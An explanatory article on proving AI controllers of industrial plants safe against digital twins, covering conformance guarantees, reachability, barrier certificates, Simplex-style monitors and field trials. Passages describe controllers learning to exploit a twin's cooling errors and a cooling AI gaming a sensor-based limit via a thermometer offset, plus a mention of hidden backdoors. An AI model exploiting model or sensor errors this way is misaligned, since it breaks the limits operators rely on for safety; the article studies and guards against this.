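A run can leave the model without causing an accident, because a proof usually leaves some margin. Suppose the tank starts no more than 2 °C too warm, the controller sends u = 0.4x and w never exceeds 0.6. The deviation then stays at or below 2 °C, while the limit is 5 °C. If w reached 3, five times the fitted bound, for one minute, the deviation would rise to 4.4 °C at most. An operator who only needs to avoid overheating could therefore accept far more than 0.01 per cent of runs leaving the model.

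This is a good reply to the eight-year figure, but whether it holds depends on how far outside the model a run goes, which coverage doesn't measure. Under the same rule, an unusually warm delivery that adds 2 °C a minute would take the tank from 2 to 5.07 °C in three minutes. The coverage calculation treats that run the same as one in which w briefly reached 0.61.

The margin also depends on the controller. A controller that keeps the valve shut up to 4.8 °C and sends u = 1 above that would still keep the tank below 5 °C for every w up to 0.6. But at 4.8 °C with the valve shut, a disturbance of 0.7 would break the limit. An AI controller trained to maximise output might well learn this behaviour if the product forms faster in a warm tank.

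A verifier can add a margin by requiring safety over a wider range than the data requires, such as every w up to 1.5. The rule u = 0.4x would pass this test for overheating, because 1.5/0.3 is exactly 5, but the controller that waits until 4.8 °C would fail. If w has never exceeded 0.6 in the records, the only bound they give on how often it exceeds 1.5 is the general one for any run outside the fitted range. A physical limit would therefore again be the best support for the larger number.

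### Joining models of separate parts

Most plants are too large to model in one piece, so it is useful to model the pump, the valve and the tank separately and then join the models. Lützow and colleagues prove, in the same work as the brake tests, that joining models preserves reachset conformance. If each model contains all the behavior of its part, the joined model contains all the behavior of the joined system, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop with a delay of at least one step.

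For a pump that feeds a tank, the pump model's band contains the real flow. Engineers pass the whole band through the tank model, which produces a temperature band for every flow in it, including the real one. With five parts that each come in three versions, a company fits 15 models instead of testing 243 complete systems.

The coverage guarantee also carries over from the parts to the whole. If every part stays within its own model in a new run, so does the whole, so the probability that the whole leaves its model is at most the sum of the probabilities that the parts leave theirs. With n runs for each part, the average coverage is at least 1 − d/(n + 1), where d is now the total number of fitted widths. With four widths across all the parts and 1,000 runs for each part, the guaranteed average coverage would be at least 99.6 per cent. But each part's test runs must resemble what the part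 will experience in the complete plant. Tests of a pump with clean water on a supplier's bench don't meet this condition if the plant pumps hot slurry.

On the brake bench, the researchers joined a neural network for the hydraulic unit to a simple friction model. The combined sets contained all eight recorded tests but were wider than those of a physics-based model fitted to the whole brake at once. The two parts had a total of 21 widths, so eight tests give a lower bound of 1 − 21/9, which is negative and guarantees nothing. The researchers say a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests, with more varied inputs. The support for joining models therefore comes from the proof, which the bench tests only illustrate.

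An AI controller is also a part that engineers join to the plant, by feedback, and the theorem is easy to misapply here. Suppose the feed can warm or cool the tank by up to 1 °C a minute. In the twin this amount stays constant throughout a run, but in the real tank it can change every minute. For any fixed sequence of commands, the twin and the tank have the same temperature range at every minute, so the twin is reachset-conformant. For example, after two minutes of constant cooling from the set temperature, both ranges go from −1.9 to 1.9 °C.

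If a controller reads the deviation x after the first minute and changes the cooling by 1.9x degrees, the reading after two minutes is always zero in the twin, because the first reading is enough to predict what the feed will do next. In the real tank, the second reading can be anything from −2 to 2 °C, since the feed may have changed in the meantime.

Lützow and colleagues avoid this mistake in their proof by combining every reading in the band with every command the controller might send for any reading in the band. In the example, this gives a range from −3.8 to 3.8 °C, which contains the real tank's temperature but is twice as wide as the range without a controller. Trace conformance is therefore usually the better choice for a feedback controller. It requires each recorded run to match a whole sequence that the twin can produce, so a twin with a constant feed would fail as soon as the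 real feed changed during a run. On the pendulum and the robot, this stricter requirement hardly increased the size of the sets.

### Correcting a learned model afterwards

Fitting widths inside a model works best if the model is a fairly simple set of equations. For a large neural network, engineers can instead calculate the reachable sets as though the network were correct, then widen them by a measured error bound obtained through conformal prediction. They record the largest error in each of k runs, sort these errors and choose one of the largest as the bound. If k is 99, the largest error in a new run has a 95 per cent probability of being no greater than the 95th smallest recorded error, provided that the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

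If engineers use the largest error on the list, the average coverage is at least k/(k + 1), the same as for one fitted width. Reaching 99.99 per cent on average takes 9,999 one-hour runs, or a little over a year. That is much less than 7.9 years, but the guarantee is weaker because there can still be a 37 per cent chance that the true coverage is below 99.99 per cent.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, used conformal prediction for controllers that act on camera images. Their world model is a neural network that turns a physical state, such as the position and angle of a pole on a cart, into the image a camera would show. A verifier passes a set of states through this network to get a set of images, passes the images through the controller to get a set of commands, and uses the equations of motion to get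 the next set of states. After 20 steps, it checks whether every possible state lies in the goal region. The researchers measured how far the system's paths under the generated images strayed from its paths under the true ones, and widened the final set by the 95 per cent bound on this error.

They tested this on three standard simulated tasks. They divided the possible starting states into thousands of small cells and counted a cell as successful if all 100 sampled runs from it reached the goal. The table shows the share of successful cells that the verifier could approve. The paper describes its labels inconsistently, but widening the sets would lower the figures only under this reading.

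| Task | Without the error bound | With the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a car up a hill | 96% | 94% |
| Swinging a pendulum to its goal | 93% | 65% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 85% | 13% |

In all three tasks, no sampled run failed when it started from a cell the verifier had approved. The guarantee made the method only slightly less useful for the car but almost useless for the pole. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the pole's instability, which makes small errors grow quickly. The cooled tank is a more favourable case because its deviations shrink by a tenth every minute, but a tank with a runaway reaction would behave more like the pole.

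Geng and colleagues' theorem covers every step, but in practice they widened only the set for the final step. Their results therefore support claims about reaching the goal, but the tank must also stay safe on the way there, and their results don't support that claim. The 95 per cent also applies to a random start from the whole region, so if one cell contains 5 per cent of the starts, every run from that cell could exceed the error bound.

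The method avoids the problem with the old controller because the researchers measured the errors while running the controller they wanted to verify. This is harmless in a simulator, but the operator of a chemical plant would have to run the unverified controller for hundreds or thousands of hours to obtain the error bound needed for the proof.

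## Proving an AI controller safe against the twin

With the range fitted in the previous section, |w| ≤ 0.6 °C a minute, the cooling valve alone can't satisfy the safety claim. If the tank starts 2 °C too cold and loses another 0.6 °C every minute, it falls below −5 after 14 minutes even with the valve shut. No controller can prevent this, because cooling water can't warm the tank. Suppose the plant adds a heater. Commands now run from −10 to 10, and each negative unit warms the tank by half a degree. The AI controller is a neural network that reads x once a minute and sends u.

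Engineers can test this network on simulated runs, prove a property of the network and the equation together, or leave the network unproved and use a simpler device to override it.

### Testing on simulated runs

A twin can simulate a million days without any risk to the plant. If none of them ends in a violation, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three days in a million would do so, provided that real days resemble the simulated ones. But the simulated days may not include the worst cases. If the simulator draws w at random from its range each minute, warm and cool minutes largely cancel, and under a controller that sends u = 0.3x the deviation has a standard deviation of about 0.5 °C. A long spell of warm feed, with w at 0.6 every minute, would push the deviation towards 2.4 °C.

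*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of simulations required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Engineers can try every hundredth of a degree between −5 and 5 with 1,001 starting points, but a system with 12 state variables needs a trillion starting points for just ten values of each. Someone can also plant a flaw deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

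Simulation is much better at finding failures, because one bad run is enough to reject a controller.

### Following every run at once

Reachability analysis tracks sets of states instead of single runs. It starts with every allowed starting state, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach in the next step, and repeats this until the end of the period. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model for that period.

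According to Schilling's *To safe AI control systems in three steps*, whether a controller reaches its goal while avoiding errors is undecidable for nonlinear systems, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Verifiers therefore calculate a set that encloses all the states the system can reach, and this set is usually larger than necessary. If the set is safe, so is the system. If it isn't, the controller may be unsafe or the set may be too large.

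For the tank, the verifier first needs limits on the network's output. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four of these are enough for a controller that outputs 0.5x for a deviation x of up to 1 °C and 0.3x + 0.2 above that, with the same pattern and opposite sign for a cold tank. Checking each piece shows that the output always lies between 0.3x and 0.5x. A network with hundreds of neurons can have far too many pieces to check one by one. Tools such as CROWN therefore replace the bend in each neuron's response with one straight line above it and one below, and carry these lines through the layers to get limits on the output.

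Suppose such a tool proves that u lies between 0.3x and 0.5x. Then 0.9x − 0.5u lies between 0.65x and 0.75x, and the next deviation is at most

0.75|x| + 0.6

A tank that starts within 2 °C is within 2.1 °C after one minute and 2.175 °C after two. A tank that starts within 2.4 °C stays there, because 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.6 is exactly 2.4. Checking one step is enough to prove that no run leaves the band, so the verifier doesn't have to work through all 1,440 minutes of the day.

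Small errors in the network or the thermometer widen the band only slightly. A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero at x = 0. If its output can fall outside the stated range by up to 0.1, the band widens to 2.6 °C. If the network is exact but the thermometer can be off by up to 0.2 °C, the band is 2.52 °C.

The band widens much more if the verifier ignores how the command depends on the state. Suppose it records only that x is between −2 and 2 and that u is between −1 and 1, and not that a warm tank always gets cooling. It then has to allow for a tank at 2 °C with the heater on, and its band grows to 2.9, 3.94 and 5.13 °C in three minutes. The proof fails even though the tank is safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early methods that passed a network's output limits to a separate reachability tool often had large over-approximation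 errors. Newer tools track how the command depends on the state, or split the starting set into small pieces and follow each one.

Tracking that dependence also requires a trace-conformant twin. If the twin is only reachset-conformant, the verifier has to combine every reading with every command, which is the calculation that fails after three minutes.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without following the runs. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, low for the starting states and high for the unsafe ones, and no allowed step may carry the system across a level in between. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give conditions for systems that move in steps and face disturbances. In the simplest version, there must be three numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that:

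- B is at most γ in every starting state;
- B is at least η in every unsafe state;
- whenever B is at most δ, it is still at most δ one step later, whatever the disturbance.

For the tank, B can be the size of the deviation, |x|, with γ = 2, δ = 2.4 and η = 5. The first two conditions follow directly from the safety claim, and the calculation above shows the third. For systems that change continuously, Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a version in which B is positive in unsafe states, at most zero in starting states, and falling along the system's path wherever it equals zero.

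The certificate has no time limit, so the twin's equation and its range for w must hold for as long as anyone relies on the proof. They must also hold everywhere inside the fence, including states that no run from the starting set would reach. A 24-hour reachability proof needs them to hold only for those 24 hours and only in the states computed as reachable.

B is hard to find for a system with many variables. One established method, sum-of-squares optimisation, works only for polynomial equations (*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, 2025). That excludes a tank whose reaction speeds up exponentially with temperature, unless engineers approximate the exponential with a polynomial and bound the error. Researchers now also train neural networks as B. A trained network is only a candidate until a program has checked the conditions at every state, and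 if the check fails, training starts again.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the two stages. They pass whole sets of states through the network during training and penalise the worst value in each set, so a penalty of zero proves the certificate valid. They tried this on 13 models with two to nine state variables and found a valid certificate for every model from all ten random starting points. On a linear model with eight variables, their method took 1 second on average, while three other tools took between 26 and 68 seconds. But on a model with exponential terms it took 19 seconds, while another tool, FOSSIL, took 0.1. The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network for each model. In further tests, a single-layer network never produced a certificate for the exponential model. None of the models included a disturbance like w.

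In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann expects certificates of this kind to matter for large systems. She thinks a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. A certificate is much easier to check than to find, so an untrusted AI system can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it. But the checker only establishes that the certificate fits the model it was given.

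### What current tools can verify

The best public comparison of verification tools is an annual competition on neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives this year's results for four tools and 12 tasks, all run on the same hardware. The networks had at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, and the plant models had at most 12 state variables. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete proofs for some of the harder tasks.

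| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Bringing a drone to a set height | 12 | 33 s | 58 min | 10 s, from a smaller starting set |
| Keeping a double pendulum within limits | 4 | No proof | 67 s | 14 min |
| Steering round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 7 min | 2 min | No proof |
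| Steering round an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 4 min, from a smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | No proof | No proof | 7 s, from a smaller starting set |

The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The spacecraft has simple equations and only four variables, but nobody has completed a proof for the full task, because the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance from the target. In CORA, the simulated runs looked stable while the computed reachable set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the cart is difficult because its control steps are frequent, and each one can add a little over-approximation.

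Splitting the starting set helps, but it can take many pieces. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 for the drone. JuliaReach could prove the drone safe only from a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction. Halving the range of each variable in a plant with 100 variables would produce 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

The two obstacle tasks use the same robot and networks of the same size, but the developers trained the second network on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the second network safe about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. A company that wants a proof should therefore plan for it when training the controller, because that is easier than looking for a better verifier afterwards.

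Sasaki and colleagues used the same tasks in 2025, and the list of solved tasks has hardly changed since. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Some research prototypes go further. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports robot experiments with systems of up to 72 dimensions. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward analysis with a backward analysis from a target set, but it starts from the premise that the most precise methods still scale poorly.

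The competition tasks are also easier than controlling a plant because most of them have no continuing disturbance. The model of a small vehicle includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration, but the JuliaReach team treated it as an unknown constant. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run, as the temperature of a tank's feed does.

Much larger proofs are possible for some systems, such as the monotone systems that Alavi and colleagues study. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The tank with its controller is monotone because a tank that is warmer now will also be warmer a minute later. To rule out overheating, a verifier can divide the states into boxes and work with the corners of each box, because every state in a box lies between its coolest and warmest corners. Ruling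 out overcooling requires a second check with the signs reversed.

This method certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, connected like a large test model of a power grid, in 787 seconds with 13,666 simulator queries. It also certified a motorway traffic model with 1,000 variables in about nine minutes. On both problems, one general-purpose method found no certificate within 12 hours and another ran out of memory.

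The method suits digital twins because it only queries a simulator and doesn't need its equations. But the user has to know that the simulator is monotone, and many plants aren't. In a chemical reactor, for example, more of one substance can mean less of another. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this generally gives looser bounds, so some safe controllers would fail the check. The oscillators are also a simplified model of a grid, without the protection settings and voltage controls that mattered in the real blackouts.

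### Reducing an industrial twin

A million-cell fluid simulation of the tank is far too large for general-purpose verification tools, and so is a plant model with thousands of pumps, valves and vessels. Engineers have to replace such a twin with a smaller model before they can prove anything about a neural network that controls it. The proof then applies to the smaller model, and extending it to the plant requires bounding every error the simplification introduced.

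For the tank, these bounds can add up to at most 1.25 °C a minute. The controller above keeps the deviation within e/0.25 when the total error is at most e each minute, and the deviation limit is 5 °C. Suppose the detailed twin is never wrong by more than 0.6 °C a minute. If averaging the million cells adds an error of up to 0.1 and replacing the valve's curve with a straight line adds up to 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the deviation stays within 3.6 °C. If a third simplification adds up to 0.4, the total is 1.3 and the proof fails. Engineers need a separate figure for each simplification to know which one to undo.

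Engineers can avoid some of this accounting by fitting the range for w directly to the difference between the one-line equation and the plant, as in the earlier examples. The 0.6 then already includes the simplification errors, but only for conditions in the records. If engineers instead compare the small model with the detailed twin, they can test any command, including those the old controller never sent. A sample of such comparisons still misses some cases, so a mathematical bound on the difference is better where one exists.

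The competition shows that a seemingly harmless simplification can change whether a controller is found safe. In one task, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved it safe. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption it found a run in which the same network violates the specification. Here the simplification made the controller look worse, but a change of timing could equally hide a real failure.

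Another task involves a network that advises a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft. The pilot can respond with any of several accelerations, and some tools simplify this by always choosing the middle one. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the network safe with the middle choice and found a near-collision with the worst one. The middle choice is the wrong simplification for a proof because it leaves out other accelerations the real pilot could choose, even though it may well be the most realistic single guess.

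### Guarding a controller nobody has proved

If the network is too large for any verifier, engineers can leave it unproved and put a monitor between it and the valve. The monitor passes on the network's command only if a simple backup controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards. Otherwise it sends the backup's command. Control engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. Schilling calls a similar safeguard around a learned controller a shield.

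For the tank, let the backup send u = 0.4x. From anywhere within the limit of 5 °C, the next deviation is at most 0.7 × 5 + 0.6, or 4.1 °C, so the backup can take over from any safe temperature. The monitor therefore needs only one test each minute:

|0.9x − 0.5u| + 0.6 ≤ 5

If x is 4 and the network sends u = 0, the left side is 4.2 and the monitor accepts the command. If x is 5 and the network sends u = 0, the left side is 5.1, so the monitor sends the backup's u = 2 instead. If x is 0, the monitor would also reject u = 10, which could take the tank to −5.6.

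The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it holds even if the network has a billion neurons or changes every night. This is a large advantage for a company that keeps retraining its controller. But the result is weaker. Verifying the network showed that the tank stays within 2.4 °C, whereas the monitor guarantees only 5 °C, which is enough for safety but perhaps not for product quality.

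The monitor needs the twin to predict accurately only one minute ahead, but for every command the network might send, since nobody has proved anything about the network. If engineers aren't sure how strongly the valve cools, the monitor can run its test twice, once with 0.5u and once with 0.3u, and reject any command that fails either. The backup has to pass the same two tests. At x = 5 with the weaker valve, the next deviation is at most 4.5 − 0.6 + 0.6, or 4.5 °C, so the backup still works.

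A backup that needs time to start must take over earlier. Suppose the cooling valve can jam shut and the backup is a separate cooling loop that takes three minutes to start. With w at its maximum, a tank at 4.6 °C warms to 4.98 °C in that time, so 4.6 °C is about the highest safe temperature at which to switch. The backup loop should also have its own thermometer. If both controllers share a thermometer that reads 1 °C too low, the monitor may accept a dangerous command and the backup will then respond too weakly.

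This design requires that the network can affect the plant only through the monitor, and that a safe backup exists. The tank has one because it cools quickly enough, but a runaway reaction may pass a point after which no available cooling can stop it. The monitor then has to act before that point, and finding it requires a reliable model of conditions the plant has never been in.

### Controllers that exploit the twin's errors

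Companies often train an AI controller on the twin before using it in the plant, because millions of trial runs would be slow and dangerous on real equipment. The training program keeps whichever behaviour scores best in the twin. A behaviour may score well because it works or because the twin simulates its effects incorrectly.

Choosing the controller with the highest score in the twin is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a training program compares 1,000 controllers that would perform equally well in the plant, and the twin's score for each contains an independent random error. The highest score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of that error on average, and comparing more controllers makes the overestimate larger.

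Errors that follow a pattern are worse, since a controller can learn to use them repeatedly. For example, the twin predicts 5 °C of cooling at u = 10, but the real valve's cooling levels off at larger openings, so the tank gets only 3.3 °C. Suppose the product forms faster in a warm tank, and the controller has advance notice of a delivery that will add 5 °C in one minute. One strategy is to cool the tank to 1 °C beforehand and send u = 4 during the delivery. This works in both the twin, which predicts 3.9 °C, and the real tank, which reaches 4.2 °C.

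Another strategy is to wait at 4.5 °C and send u = 10 when the delivery arrives. The twin predicts 4.05 °C, comfortably within the limit, and more product because the tank stays warm for longer, so training will favour this strategy. In the real tank it leads to 5.7 °C. The designers asked the training program to find the best behaviour in the twin, and it did, but that behaviour depends on cooling that the real tank doesn't have.

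Dalrymple and colleagues note that designers often leave a gap between the objectives they specify and what they intend, and that researchers have observed the resulting problems in existing AI systems. A gap between the twin and the facility can cause the same problems even if the specification is perfect.

A proof protects against this only if its error range holds for the commands the new controller sends. With a range of −0.6 to 0.6 °C, taken from the old controller's records, a verifier would approve the late, hard cooling, because those records contain no command above u = 2. Verifying the controller on the twin it was trained on can't reveal an error in that twin. A second model, built by other people from separate measurements, is a better check, although both teams can make the same mistake about a valve that neither has tested at full opening.

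Engineers can also make the exploit less rewarding during training by varying the valve's effect at random between runs, so that a strategy has to work with weak cooling as well as strong. This reduces performance somewhat if the twin was already accurate. It still seems worthwhile for a controller that searches hard for small gains, because such a controller is the most likely to find errors in the twin.

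### What the proof is worth over a year

Even a carefully chosen range for w may occasionally fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give the guarantee over n steps as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the probability of error per step. If each step is one minute and ε is one in a million, the guarantee over a year is only about 0.59. A barrier certificate has no time limit, but this figure keeps falling because the model could be wrong in any additional minute.

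The formula applies only if ε is the probability of an error in each minute given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only the average rate of errors, not how they cluster, the guaranteed figure is 1 − nε, which is about 0.47. To reach 99.9 per cent over a year by either formula, ε would have to be about one in 525 million per minute, which is too low to establish by observing a tank.

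The margin the verified controller leaves helps more, because an accident then usually takes several bad minutes in a row. That would be almost impossible if the errors were independent and each had a probability of one in a million. But an unusually warm delivery lasts several minutes, so the first bad minute makes a second and third likely. The safety case then depends on how often such deliveries arrive and whether a switch in the feed pipe stops them.

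## AI controllers in working facilities

Companies have already let AI systems control cooling plants and part of a chemical plant without using a digital twin to prove them safe. They relied on trials and on older controls that could take over.

### Cooling two sites

A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of large buildings. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment company Trane tested a learned controller on two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its commands which ones earn the most reward, and they rewarded low energy use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 per cent on the campus and 13 per cent at the complex,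 compared with Trane's hand-written rules.

Every five minutes, the controller evaluates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the extreme values of 24 measured quantities that have limits. The controller discards any combination that seems likely to break a limit and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. About one time in twenty, it tries a combination whose results are less certain to learn more.

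The controller adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average as a safety margin. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F, and the networks predict a maximum of 44.5 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.7 °F. The total is 45.2 °F, so the controller rejects that combination. But this margin reflects only how much the predictions differ, and because the networks all learn from the same records, they can all make the same error.

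Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant, and they consider it an advantage of reinforcement learning that it doesn't need a detailed physical model. However, their networks are arguably a digital twin, at level 1 of the scale Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, because they model one particular plant, learn from its new data every day and help choose its settings.

In the old controller's records, Trane's rules had kept many settings the same throughout, so at first the networks ignored the settings and could still forecast well. An average error score didn't reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge and the plant's records. For example, two chillers use more power than one when little cooling is needed, but less when a lot is needed. The testers changed the number of chillers in the input and checked whether the predicted energy use changed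 by about the right amount. The team came to decide whether to deploy a new version mainly by the average result over a few dozen such relationships.

To fix the networks, the team removed inputs that the networks relied on instead of the settings, even where this increased the average error. They also trained the networks only on data from days when the AI controller was running, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. This choice supports the case for test signals, because the AI controller had varied its commands much more than the old rules had. But the trial was too short to measure how much each change helped.

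To compare energy use, the researchers alternated daily between the AI controller and Trane's rules at each plant for three months. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They found smaller savings in hot weather and at high demand. The tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, so savings over a full year could differ.

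The team wrote 59 safety limits on commands, which the software could guarantee by checking each command before sending it. The 24 limits on measured quantities would hold only if the networks predicted correctly, so Luo and colleagues considered them impossible to guarantee. In one of the trials, the controller met these limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some limits were too tight, and others conflicted, leaving no permitted command. The facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so precisely before.

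Trane's rules took over automatically if the AI controller broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable command. Staff could also switch the AI controller off at any time, and only a person could switch it back on. This arrangement resembles the monitor and backup controller described earlier, but nobody had proved that Trane's rules could recover from every state in which they might take over.

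One of the controller's successes shows a weakness of limits on sensor readings. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the shared thermometer would read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues list this as an efficiency gain, which it is if the shared thermometer is right. If that thermometer reads low, the water is at 47 °F and the controller is breaking the limit without anyone noticing. This matters little in an office building, but the same kind of error could make a chemical reactor dangerous.

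*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one Google used in its data centres. Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning matters little for a safety claim, because either way software would choose commands using a model's predictions.

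### A distillation column in Japan

A controller can learn on a simulator before it runs the real plant. Degrave and colleagues trained one this way in 2022 to control the magnets of the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device in Switzerland. The Japanese companies ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa trained another for a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

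Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automatic control had not managed. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies replaced this manual work. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers then examined the controller's behaviour and trained it further if they couldn't explain an action or if the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted.

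After that, the companies let it control the valves directly. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,400 times in that period. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the trial lasted almost a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that ENEOS then formally adopted the controller. According to Control Global, it has been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

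Yokogawa says the controller cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The evidence for this is weaker than for the cooling trials. Yokogawa sells the technology and supported the Control Global article, which reports a talk by an ENEOS manager at a Yokogawa conference. Neither account describes a comparison as careful as alternating days, though the saving is large enough that some of it is probably real.

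Rule-based limits restricted the controller's commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block or stop a dangerous operation) stayed active. Operators could return to conventional control at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Neither account mentions a proof or describes how closely the simulator's predictions matched the real column. The long record is good evidence that the controller works in normal production, but weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose the column had run for 35,000 hours (four years) without a pause and the controller had never failed. If the hours were independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that failures happen less often than about once every 16 months. The interlocks would have to stop any such failure from becoming an accident.

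ENEOS also changed the plant during a maintenance shutdown and kept using the same controller afterwards. Yokogawa presents this as a sign that the controller is robust, which is plausible. If the controller's safety had been proved using a model, engineers would have had to check whether the model still matched the modified column before relying on the proof again.

### Testing a safety controller for a welding robot

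Researchers at Sheffield, York and Bremen built a digital twin of a real factory cell to test a safety controller without endangering anyone. Covid-19 restrictions had also limited their access to physical sites. In the cell, a robot carries parts between a spot-welding machine and a table that it shares with a human operator. One side of the cell is open, so the operator can walk in. A laser scanner at the base of the welding machine and a light barrier at the table detect people.

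*A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics* (Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues, 2021) describes a digital twin, built in the game engine Unity, that models the robot, the welder, both sensors and the operator. Its geometry comes from measurements of the cell or from the cell's design files. Each part of the twin can run as a pure simulation, follow its physical counterpart, or exchange data with it in both directions. This lets a company add a machine to the twin before buying it and connect the real machine later.

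The researchers synthesised the safety controller, meaning that software generated it from a formal description. It is not a neural network. The researchers say their approach involves probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a formal model is to violate a requirement. They then tested the controller before deployment by running the twin disconnected from the factory.

Douthwaite and colleagues conclude that the framework can provide adequate evidence to assess claims about the controller's safety virtually. This seems fair for questions of geometry, such as whether a person can reach the robot without crossing a sensor's field of view. It is less convincing for stopping distances, because Unity provides only basic physics and the delay in a real brake has to be measured. The operator is even harder to model. The twin uses an automated figure with adjustable behaviour, and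 Douthwaite and colleagues acknowledge that real human decisions would be difficult to simulate. They suggest connecting a real person through virtual reality, but these more realistic tests would still cover only what that person did.

The runs in Unity are tests, and the model checking covers only the formal model, so neither proves that the real cell is safe.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

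Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to put AI controllers with quantitative safety guarantees into real use. David Dalrymple, who was first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published the first plan for ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024. Under that plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and safety specifications. They would also search for proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. A "gatekeeper" would then keep each controller within the agreed limits.

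Many of the proposed applications were physical, such as balancing electricity grids and controlling medical devices. One was updating grid models as people install rooftop solar panels, which is much of what a grid twin does. Dalrymple wanted processes that scientists already understood and could measure, with an existing controller for comparison. Closed industrial facilities often meet these conditions. The applications part of the programme aimed for an organisation to keep such a system in production use.

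Dalrymple also hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase of applications and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. In a separate call, it offered one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

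ARIA then cancelled the £18 million grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the latest frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA decided instead to expand the programme's mathematical tools and use them to check software and hardware as well as controllers of physical systems.

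Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections, including those in power grids and water systems. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so he wanted earlier results from work in information technology, where feedback is faster. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems doing long research tasks.

In 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of physical applications too, while letting existing projects finish. ARIA explains on the programme's website that it had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. That plan depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which ARIA thinks recent progress has ruled out.

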